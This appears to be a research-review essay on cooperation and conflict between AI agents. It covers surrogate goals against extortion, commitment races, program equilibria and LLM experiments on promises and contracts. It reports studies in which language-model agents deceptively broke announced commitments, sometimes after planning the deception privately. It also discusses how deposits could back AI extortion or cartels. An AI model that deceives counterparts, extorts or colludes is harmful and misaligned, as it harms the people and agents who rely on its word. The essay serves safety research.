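### Safe Pareto improvements

Bob could instead offer Alice a fixed payment to leave him alone. But they would have to agree on what would happen without the deal, and Alice has a strong incentive to exaggerate how far she would go. With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't have to predict who would win.

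Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is a safe Pareto improvement if this holds however the parties would have acted without it.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each pair of numbers gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

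| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes and the relative size of the risks, so neither has a reason to play differently. A player who expected to win by daring should still expect to win, and a crash now does much less harm. In the formal definition, the researchers first remove any action that a sensible player would never choose. The remaining actions in the two games must then match one to one, with each player's new payoff equal to m × (old payoff) + b, where m is positive. No outcome in the new game may be worse for anyone than its match in the old game, and at least one must be better for someone.

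The players need a way to produce the new payoffs. In this example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, because swerving is always better. But both players can agree in advance that if the first writes "dare" on a piece of paper and the second writes "swerve", the second will concede and the first will give back 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they choose at random between a real crash and both swerving, with odds that give each −2 on average.

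Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé used another method, which they call renegotiation, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their players are programs that respond to one another's code. The programs work out what they would have done by default, and if the result would be wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both.

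Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that, in randomly generated games, such improvements are substantially more common and larger when players can pay each other than under earlier methods. If outsiders can also bet on the result, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. These results assume that the players can make binding agreements, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

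### Will threateners switch targets?

A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes in it. If she thinks it is a bluff, she will threaten to run the advertisements, and Bob's expected loss goes back to 19. If a share b of threateners target the surrogate goal instead, his expected loss is 19 − 10b, so a surrogate goal that nobody believes in leaves him no better or worse off than having none.

Once Bob's agent really cares about burning money, he also has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites them to threaten to burn money. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start. He hopes that threateners might one day be able to check that an agent has the goal by simulating it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments other people can verify afterwards.

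The agent must not give in more often than before. If it gave in to every surrogate threat, Bob would lose 10 each time instead of 9, and extortion would become more profitable. The number of threats could roughly double before Bob was worse off than without the surrogate goal, but an automated threatener could easily send that many. If the agent gave in less often, because it knew that burning money was harmless, Alice would go back to threatening the advertisements.

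Alice must also be no worse off threatening the surrogate goal, or she has no reason to switch. Baumann worries that she might even punish Bob for adopting the goal by harming something he really values. But the surrogate threat shouldn't be too attractive to her either. Baumann points out that death threats are illegal while making a platinum sphere is not, so a surrogate goal could remove some of the protection that criminal law provides. He explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the balance is hard to get right because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

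If the agent gave in equally often to real and surrogate threats, Alice would be indifferent between them and might still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. If it gave in to 90% of surrogate threats but only 85% of real ones, Alice would have a reason to choose the surrogate threat. However, if she had never heard of the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss would rise from 19 to 23.5.

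Alice could also threaten Bob's real goal and his surrogate goal at once to put more pressure on him. Baumann's answer is a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres, so that Alice can increase the pressure without also threatening the real goal. Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people care about the same thing. A threat to kill someone puts pressure on the whole family, but if each relative has a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat affects them all.

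### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to decide whether to give in. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each threat to estimate how often a model gave in.

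They compared four ways to make a model treat the two threats alike:

- Prompting: explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: train the model further on example answers, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it does to real ones.
- Three steps: ask the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, have it rewrite any such threat as the matching real one, and then get its answer to the rewritten message.
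- Three steps with training: use the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation. When the model decides, its input contains only the rewritten threat, so information that nothing real is at stake can't influence the decision.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method a close second and prompting far behind. Both of the better methods also left responses to real threats almost unchanged. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced valid results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

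The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. In these, the three-step method changed the model's behaviour by about 1–5%, prompting by a little over 5% and fine-tuning by about 9%. Prompting changed behaviour by more than 10% when the model had to answer without reasoning first. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some general tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

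The experiment is good evidence that an agent can treat a harmless threat like a real one, at least when the agent has only two possible answers. A real business could also respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The study involved no threateners, so we can't tell from it whether they would believe the surrogate goal was real or threaten it instead. Bob could secretly turn off the three-step program, and Alice has no obvious way to check.

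The researchers trained their models in April 2024, and all the models they tested are now old. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for one researcher's work and for all the computing except what AI companies provided free.

### Measuring the ability to coerce

In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, 639,830 kronor (less than $70,000 at the time) to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. The project would also model the risks from different levels of that ability. Developers could use these measures to find out whether a new model is better at extortion than the last one.

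Agents need credible commitments for cooperation as well as for extortion, so training a model to score badly on a test of credible commitment might also make it worse at honest bargaining. A detailed test could also help extortionists by showing them which models and methods are most effective.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says it gave $500,000 to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for research on the theory of cooperation between machines. It also reports giving $450,000 to a project on negotiation between language models, with defence against coercion listed as a possible benefit. Neither grant was mainly about threats.

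### Is this already a job for deterrence theorists?

Competition law and financial regulation do little to make AI systems resistant to threats. Competition authorities can act when a dominant company bullies its rivals, and California now bans coercing sellers into adopting an algorithm's prices, but neither rule helps an agent decide how to respond to a threat. Market regulators can punish some manipulative trades, but extortion can also happen outside markets.

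Arms control is closer to this problem because it deals with threats. Hatz leads a working group on AI governance at a Swedish centre for nuclear disarmament, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has studied the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security. But the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for both Hatz's coercion project and the institute's study. They are therefore stronger evidence that arms control experts can help than that the field would have done this work without the foundation's money.

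Deterrence theorists could reasonably reply that they solved the important problems decades ago. In 1960 Thomas Schelling explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Daniel Ellsberg worked out how likely it must be that a threat will be carried out before the victim should give in. The 10% threshold in Bob's case comes from his work. Later scholars, including Todd Sechser, have treated coercion as a form of bargaining. None of this depends on whether the players are human. Companies that sell AI agents can use the same work, and they have a commercial reason to, because nobody wants an agent that hands over money to anyone who asks.

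This argument is strong on theory. Oesterheld and colleagues already build on Schelling, Ellsberg and Sechser, and a funder shouldn't pay anyone to rediscover that threats must be credible. Commercial pressure will probably also stop models from giving in to trivial threats, such as ones about pineapple pizza.

But deterrence theory usually takes people's goals as given, because a president can't choose to care about an arbitrary object such as a platinum sphere. A developer can choose what an AI agent will respond to before anyone threatens it, and can train millions of copies to respond the same way. Developers can't learn from Schelling's work how to do that without spoiling the model's other behaviour. Companies may also prefer agents that simply refuse, because refusal is easier to explain to customers than a surrogate goal such as protecting other people's banknotes. If threateners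 respond with agents that never back down, refusal will lead those agents to carry out the kind of threats that surrogate goals are meant to make harmless.

Researchers could next run a fairly cheap experiment in which one language model threatens another. They would tell the threatening model about the other's surrogate goal and let it choose what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. If the threatening model kept choosing real harm, or extracted much more with surrogate threats than with real ones, surrogate goals would need a different design.

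## Who works on commitments that AI agents can make and trust?

A policy of refusing to give in to threats protects an agent only if others believe it will stick to it. Promises to pay, to keep a secret or to leave another agent's files alone also depend on being believed. All of them need a commitment device, something that holds the agent to its word. People use contracts, courts and reputations for this, but Anthropic says AI agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

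### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator's power over an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to pay more won't work if the seller knows the buyer's limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off, but with the bet it leaves him $4,000 worse off. The seller can now only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

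The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. The third person would have reason to accept, since they would get nothing from the bet if the house sold for $16,000.

The seller may also have committed himself. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding as soon as its author signs it. If the buyer signs a final offer of $16,000 while the seller signs a final demand for $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have gained from many of the prices in between.

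Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Software might provide one, with both of these effects.

### Chicken and commitment races

In the game of Chicken from the previous section, two drivers heading towards each other get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1.

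If the first driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the second can only choose between −9 for driving straight and 1 for swerving, so the second swerves and the first gets 5. But the second driver has the same option, and if each throws away the wheel before seeing what the other has done, both get −9.

Suppose drivers who haven't committed always swerve, and let p be the chance that the other driver has committed. Committing without looking gives an average of 5(1 − p) − 9p, or 5 − 14p. Waiting gives an average of 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Committing is therefore better when p is below one in six. If both drivers commit with a probability of one in six, they crash in one game out of 36 on average and get about 2.67 each, which is less than the 3 they would get if neither could commit.

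*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices will give in to another agent's commitment, however unfair, once it is too late to change it, because giving in is then its best option. This rewards whoever commits first, so every such agent has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

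Commitments can lead to conflict even between AIs with good intentions. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of a fair bargain. Suppose they have to divide 100 units, and the first AI can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets 33 and the second 67. If the first AI has committed to the Nash solution and the second to Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 117 units between them, and each has committed to fight rather than accept less.

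One objection is that any AI capable of doing serious harm would see this coming. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit applies before the AI has finished thinking. He also expected commitment to be easier for an AI than for a person, since it might only have to change its own code. But he held these claims weakly and wasn't sure the problem was big. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued the opposite for superintelligent AI (ASI), but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still hoped to show that a small overlap between two sides' demands need not lead to disaster.

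Today's agents are poorly placed to enter such a race because their owners can usually rewrite their instructions at any time. Other agents therefore have little reason to believe that their commitments are irreversible, and can't put much trust in their promises.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other's code could use commitments to cooperate, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once:

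| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitments, two self-interested players would both defect and get 1 each, although cooperating would have given them 2 each. Suppose instead that each player submits a program to play for it, and that each program can read the other before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player could gain by replacing only its own. In the simplest example, each program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise.

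Two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither gains by switching, and they cooperate without a court or any prospect of meeting again. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and trace it to papers that predate Tennenholtz's.

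CliqueBot cooperates only with agents whose code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one company writes CliqueBot in C++ and another writes it in Python, the two versions defect against each other. This is a weakness because competing developers will hardly ever run identical agents.

One repair is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, because each needs a proof about what the other will do. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

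1. If the statement had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate.
2. The statement would then be true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, regardless of the programming language. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The 2016 paper showed that programs with limited computing power can cooperate in the way FairBot does.

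Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run each other before choosing whether to cooperate, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. If each program always ran the other first, neither would ever finish. In an earlier solution by Oesterheld, the program cooperates with a small probability, ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If ε is 10%, a chain of simulations between two such programs stops after nine on average. The last program cooperates, and each program before it copies that choice, so the first one cooperates too.

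With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. They proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to.

That includes very unequal outcomes. The players still have to settle on one, and a player that submits its program first could demand most of the gains, as in the game of Chicken. The theory also assumes that each agent runs the code it shows.

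### How language models handle promises

Language models make these ideas easier to test because they can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time, even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. An agent with that accuracy would still misjudge about one program in six and so enter some bad agreements.

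The researchers then had agents running Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against one another. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But when more successful types of agent became more common over time, a population of honest agents was stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

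Most agents will have to rely on what other agents tell them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six different games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted, with no obligation to do what it had announced.

How often a model acted against its own announcement depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan had already described the deception more than 90% of the time. A buyer who tested a model in only one of these games could easily misjudge how often it would do this in others.

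Not all the broken promises did harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off. Misunderstandings between models may be a bigger problem. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as mere talk. Some models earned more than others from the first round, and the gap lasted all ten rounds.

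Binding agreements worked much better. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games in which each player can gain by leaving cooperation to the others. They then added arrangements that can make cooperation in each player's interest. Under a contract, the players agreed on payments that depended on what each player did. With a mediator, they could hand their decision to a third party that followed a published rule. In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which more successful models became more common.

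| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their former partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts did best because they spell out how the incentives have changed, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's record. More information about past behaviour made the models less cooperative.

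Some of the bargains were unequal, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The experiment also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, so it shows what agents could achieve with a reliable commitment device but not how to build one.

An agent can break a promise without intending to cheat. For example, it might promise to check a price tomorrow when it can't run again after the conversation ends. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that agents can't deliver. Its definition of a commitment covers who owes what to whom, the condition that triggers the duty, the time allowed, and what would release the agent. Any system for enforcing promises between agents would need to record much the same details.

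### Courts, escrow and inspectors

Older institutions already make promises credible, but they were mostly designed for people, companies and states.

| Source of trust | Why others believe the promise | Machine speed | Across borders | Agents without a legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | A court can make the owner pay | Fast to agree, slow to enforce | Possible, but costly | Only through an owner |
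| UN model law on automated contracting | A contract made by software is valid | Fast to agree, slow to enforce | Only where countries have adopted it | Only through a user |
| Escrow | Somebody else already holds the money | Yes, if software can check the condition | Yes, if both sides trust the holder | Yes, if the agent controls an account |
| Arms-control inspection | The other side would notice cheating in time to respond | No | Yes | No, it binds states |

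Schelling explained why contract law helps the person making a promise. Companies have a legal "right" to be sued, and without it nobody would lend them money or sign a contract with them. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the value of its promise depends on whether the other party can hold its owner to it. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so a company can often collect from an owner abroad, but going to arbitration makes sense for a large contract and not for a $20 job. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds the familiar problem that contracts can't cover every situation and are expensive to enforce.

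The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed what the software did. The software's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional provision stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. That might help somebody like Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, if the organisers had reason to suspect a mistake. But the model law has no force until a country enacts it, and its rules on who is bound by a contract don't make anyone more likely to keep a promise.

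Escrow is more useful for small, fast deals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player always gains 1 by defecting. If each player first deposits more than 1 with a third party, and loses the deposit by defecting, cooperating becomes the better choice. If the third party catches only half of all defections, the deposit has to be more than 2. A program on a blockchain (a "smart contract") can hold the deposits and release them within seconds or minutes.

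Software can easily check whether a payment has arrived, but not whether a translation is good or an agent has kept a secret. Someone both sides trust has to report those facts. *Conditional Recall* points out that mediators may have interests of their own.

As with military AI, inspectors can't yet check software the way they check missiles. Schelling described a different approach. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. Similarly, a company might promise that its agent won't delete another company's files. It could then ask the owner of the shared system to remove the agent's permission to delete them, so that nobody needs to predict what the agent will do.

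### What is left to design

A commitment device for agents with different owners should let them make promises that depend on what others do, check one another's promises, and get out of a commitment after a mistake. It should also be hard to use for extortion. Existing tools handle conditional promises best, since these are routine in contracts and escrow.

Checking commitments is harder, for the same reasons that military AI is hard to inspect. Agents could partly avoid this by handing the promised action to a short program that both sides can read. For example, a language model might negotiate a price while twenty lines of code hold and release the payment. This doesn't work for a promise to give honest advice, which no short program could carry out.

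Being able to cancel a commitment can protect people, but any loophole the other side can see makes the commitment less believable, as Schelling noted about threats. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. The code had worked as written, so it offered no remedy, and most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the blockchain that undid the theft. An easy way to cancel would have helped the investors.

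Extortion may be the hardest problem, because deposits can back threats as well as promises. In the previous section's example, Alice loses 1 if she carries out her threat against Bob, so he may suspect a bluff. If she puts down a deposit of 2, which she loses if Bob refuses and she does nothing, she loses less by carrying out the threat. Cartels could use deposits too. In the market with two sellers, undercutting earned a seller almost 500 extra in one round. If each seller put down a deposit of 500 that it would lose by charging less than 20, neither would gain by undercutting. Unlike tacit collusion, this cartel wouldn't need patient sellers, and it would work even if they never met again.

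Schelling's distinction between threats and promises suggests a partial defence against threats. The recipient of a promise can release the other side from it, but a threat works only if its target can't cancel it. A platform could therefore refuse to enforce any commitment that its recipient can't cancel. A seller waiting for payment wouldn't cancel the buyer's promise, but the target of a threat would cancel it at once.

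This rule would not stop cartels, because the sellers want the agreement and the customers who pay the higher prices aren't part of it. It would also enforce a ransomware gang's promise to restore the victim's data, which makes paying the ransom more attractive. And Alice could make her threat on a platform without the rule. Even with the rule, a platform would need to exclude known extortionists and let competition authorities see its agreements.

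### The people and the protocols

Vincent Conitzer co-wrote three of the studies described above, those led by Shi, Tewolde and Cooper. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to set up his laboratory, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also thank the foundation for funding. The foundation lists a $140,000 grant to Harvard researchers for methods that let an agent commit to a strategy that leads others to cooperate, and a $123,682 grant to Joseph Halpern at Cornell. Halpern's project includes ways for agents to signal their intentions and to reward or punish each other for how reliable those signals are.

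The June 2026 funding call covers most of the missing pieces. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* groups the relevant research under four headings:

- Identity: how to identify an agent that its owner can copy, modify or merge with another, and how to withdraw its credentials.
- Verification: how an agent can prove what it is authorised to do or what it has done, including with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else.
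- Reputation: how to keep records that agents can't easily manipulate, and how to settle disputes or end an agreement that has broken down.
- Commitment: how agents can bind themselves without an outside enforcer, including by delegating to smaller agents whose code others can check.

The funders particularly want commitments that depend on each other and that agents can verifiably revoke. They also ask for defences against threats and against Sybil attacks, in which one owner poses as many separate agents. Reputation depends on Sybil defences because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Most of the models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment handled reputation poorly even though no agent could change its name.

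Industry is building the basic connections between agents faster than researchers are studying them. A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced later that year, uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A signed mandate helps a shop show that the customer agreed to a purchase, but it doesn't make the shop's agent keep a promise about quality or stop two agents from sabotaging each other's work.

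Schmidt Sciences writes that such protocols tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security, and that companies find it hard to switch once a protocol has spread. The funders therefore prefer to test and strengthen existing protocols instead of paying for replacements. This is sensible, because a safer protocol helps only if people use it. But if an existing protocol doesn't support a safeguard such as the right to cancel, its owners would have to agree to add it.

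Commercial companies will probably solve the parts of this problem that affect payments, because fraud costs them money. They have less reason to check whether their tools also help cartels and extortionists, who may be paying customers. Tewolde is studying whether devices that help agents cooperate also help them collude. He proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents AI companies publish about their models, which would list what a device guarantees, how it performed in tests and which safety failures researchers observed.

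The June call excludes purely conceptual work. It also excludes work on simple games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. It would therefore be a poor fit for research on commitment races, which nobody can yet study in deployed systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk comes closest to working on them with its April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which could reduce the damage when two commitments clash.

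## How much does existing coverage lower the value of another grant?

A funder will overestimate how neglected interaction harms are if they ignore the work of competition authorities, market regulators and arms-control experts, but will conclude that nothing is left to do if they count every dollar spent on it. AI safety researchers have argued about how to count adjacent work since at least 2020, when the dispute was over academic computer science.

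### Counting the academics

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) quotes several very low early estimates of the effort going into AI safety, including a 2018 total of $9.09 million and a 2017 estimate of fewer than 100 people. But the 2018 total left out work on topics such as verification, auditing and transparency that was done for reasons other than AI safety. Leech argues that some of this work would still help make advanced AI safe, so the field was less neglected than it looked.

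He started with a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and estimated how much of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present-day systems safer. CS is the part of capability research that also makes present-day systems safer. SL is the part of present-day safety research that also helps with advanced AI.

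Suppose there are 90,000 academics and, using percentages invented for illustration, C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 people. Leech assumed that adjacent work was worth 80% less than work aimed at advanced AI, so the 585 would equal 117 people working on advanced AI. One review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these assumptions the academics would have contributed about as much as the dedicated field. Halving both CS and SL would reduce the 117 to 38.

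Leech was confident that academics made a notable contribution, but not about its size. He left out industry, other academic disciplines, and advantages of universities such as experienced supervisors and influence on policy. Even so, he thought his argument probably didn't change the priority of AI safety, because the field was still extremely small compared with investment in making AI more capable.

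### What the critics disputed

Buck, a commenter, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on other things would seldom solve its core problems. Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, but had also named two from dedicated safety researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Buck guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the useful work by value.

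Another commenter agreed with Buck, noting that universities employ a huge number of people who study animals. Some of their research bears on sentience and farming, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. The comparison shows that the size of a neighbouring field means little until somebody estimates how much of its work is useful. It doesn't refute Leech, who counted only a small part of academic AI research.

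A field may contribute little even if its name matches the problem. A third commenter, who was introducing AI systems into hospital radiology, believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the systems work inside. Vojta Kovařík was unsure how much useful work is lost when researchers don't have the risks from advanced AI in mind. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%.

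Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's main point but noted that most problems benefit from adjacent work. Counting that work should therefore lower AI safety's ranking only if AI safety benefits from it more than other problems do. Leech replied that the absolute amount of adjacent work still matters, because researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

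Todd's point also applies to the choice between interaction harms. Adjacent work helps with some of them more than others, so a funder can't ignore it when ranking them. For example, economists and regulators have done far more on AI pricing than anyone has done on AI extortion.

### A simple model of marginal value

Let A be the money aimed at a problem and B the money spent on adjacent work. Let d be the relevance of the adjacent work, meaning how much a dollar of it achieves compared with a dollar of targeted work. The effective total is then A + dB. If each doubling of this total produces the same amount of progress, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, progress grows with its logarithm, and the marginal value of a targeted dollar is proportional to:

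1 ÷ (A + dB)

In the table, A is $10 million a year and B is $200 million. Both figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual field.

| Relevance of adjacent work (d) | Effective total | Value of the next targeted dollar, compared with no adjacent work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $190 million | 5% |
| 0.2 | $50 million | 20% |
| 0.05 | $20 million | 50% |
| 0.02 | $14 million | 71% |
| 0.01 | $12 million | 83% |

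So a relevance of 0.2 cuts the value of the next dollar by four fifths, while a relevance of 0.01 cuts it by only a sixth. Kovařík's two guesses correspond to the rows for 0.9 and 0.02, and a grant is almost 14 times as valuable at 0.02 as at 0.9.

Leech's 80% discount corresponds to d = 0.2, but only for work he had already judged relevant. In the example with 90,000 academics, d for the whole field would be 0.65% × 0.2, or about 0.0013. A sceptic who multiplied the whole field's budget by 0.2 would overstate the coverage by a factor of about 150.

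The percentages in the last column are also the share of all effective work that the targeted money pays for. In the second row, for example, it pays for $10 million of $50 million. Buck's guess of 70% therefore gives the answer directly, without estimates of B or d. This method may be more practical, because it is much easier for an expert to list a field's most important results and check who produced them than to break down a government agency's budget.

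Under the formula, a funder could also add effective work by raising d. With B at $200 million, raising d from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much effective work as $2 million of new targeted funding. A grant that persuaded economists or security scholars to devote slightly more of their research to AI agents could be worth more than one that paid for the research directly. Kovařík similarly said that there could be huge gains if more academics worked on safety for the right reasons.

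The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for a 2023 contest in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. According to the foundation, 117 teams submitted 672 entries and competed for $10,000 in prizes. That is a lot of effort for the money, though some teams would probably have worked on similar problems anyway.

d probably changes as a field grows. One of Leech's commenters suggested that general research lays the foundations for solving many specific problems, but further unfocused work helps less and less with any one of them. If so, doubling the number of competition economists would reduce the value of a grant on AI pricing by less than the formula implies.

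### Why relevance differs between price-fixing and threats

Competition economists and AI safety funders want to learn much the same things from research on pricing agents: when the agents keep prices high and how to stop them. An economist's results can therefore be useful to these funders even if the economist doesn't care about advanced AI. Economists produced the best-known evidence, including the Q-learning experiment and the study of German petrol stations, and some of them now study language models. By Buck's method, targeted money has paid for a fairly small share of the important work.

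This applies only to the part of competition policy that deals with algorithms. Merger reviews and searches of executives' emails do almost nothing to explain how two language models respond to each other's prices.

Police, governments and deterrence theorists deal with human extortion, but their aims differ from those of researchers on threat resistance, and they have little reason to find out how to give a model a surrogate goal. A small group supported by the Center on Long-Term Risk ran the first experiment on that. By Buck's method, targeted funding accounts for a much larger share of the work on this problem.

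Suppose d is 0.2 for price-fixing and 0.01 for threat resistance, with A and B as in the table. If the two problems were equally important and equally tractable, the next dollar would do about four times as much good if spent on threat resistance as on price-fixing. Nobody has measured either value of d, but it would be surprising if they were close.

Old theory also makes the comparison harder, because the formula counts only the opportunities that adjacent work uses up. Schelling's and Ellsberg's results made research on threats to AI agents more productive, since researchers could start from them at no cost.

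### Regulators as users of research

Another comment under Leech's post distinguished areas of safety research that can replace each other from areas that are both needed. Neglecting one of two methods does no harm if either would solve the problem, but if the solution needs both, progress on the first makes the second more valuable.

Technical research and regulation may complement each other. Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a 2020 survey of research areas that technical solutions make political demands on AI companies easier to enforce. Legislators and professional bodies usually require only what seems achievable. A company can say that a proposed rule is impossible to follow if the method it requires is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if the method is one year away or already exists. Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to predict what societies would demand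 over the next 10 to 30 years and start on the solutions early. He thought this was the most important thing they could do to help humanity survive advanced AI.

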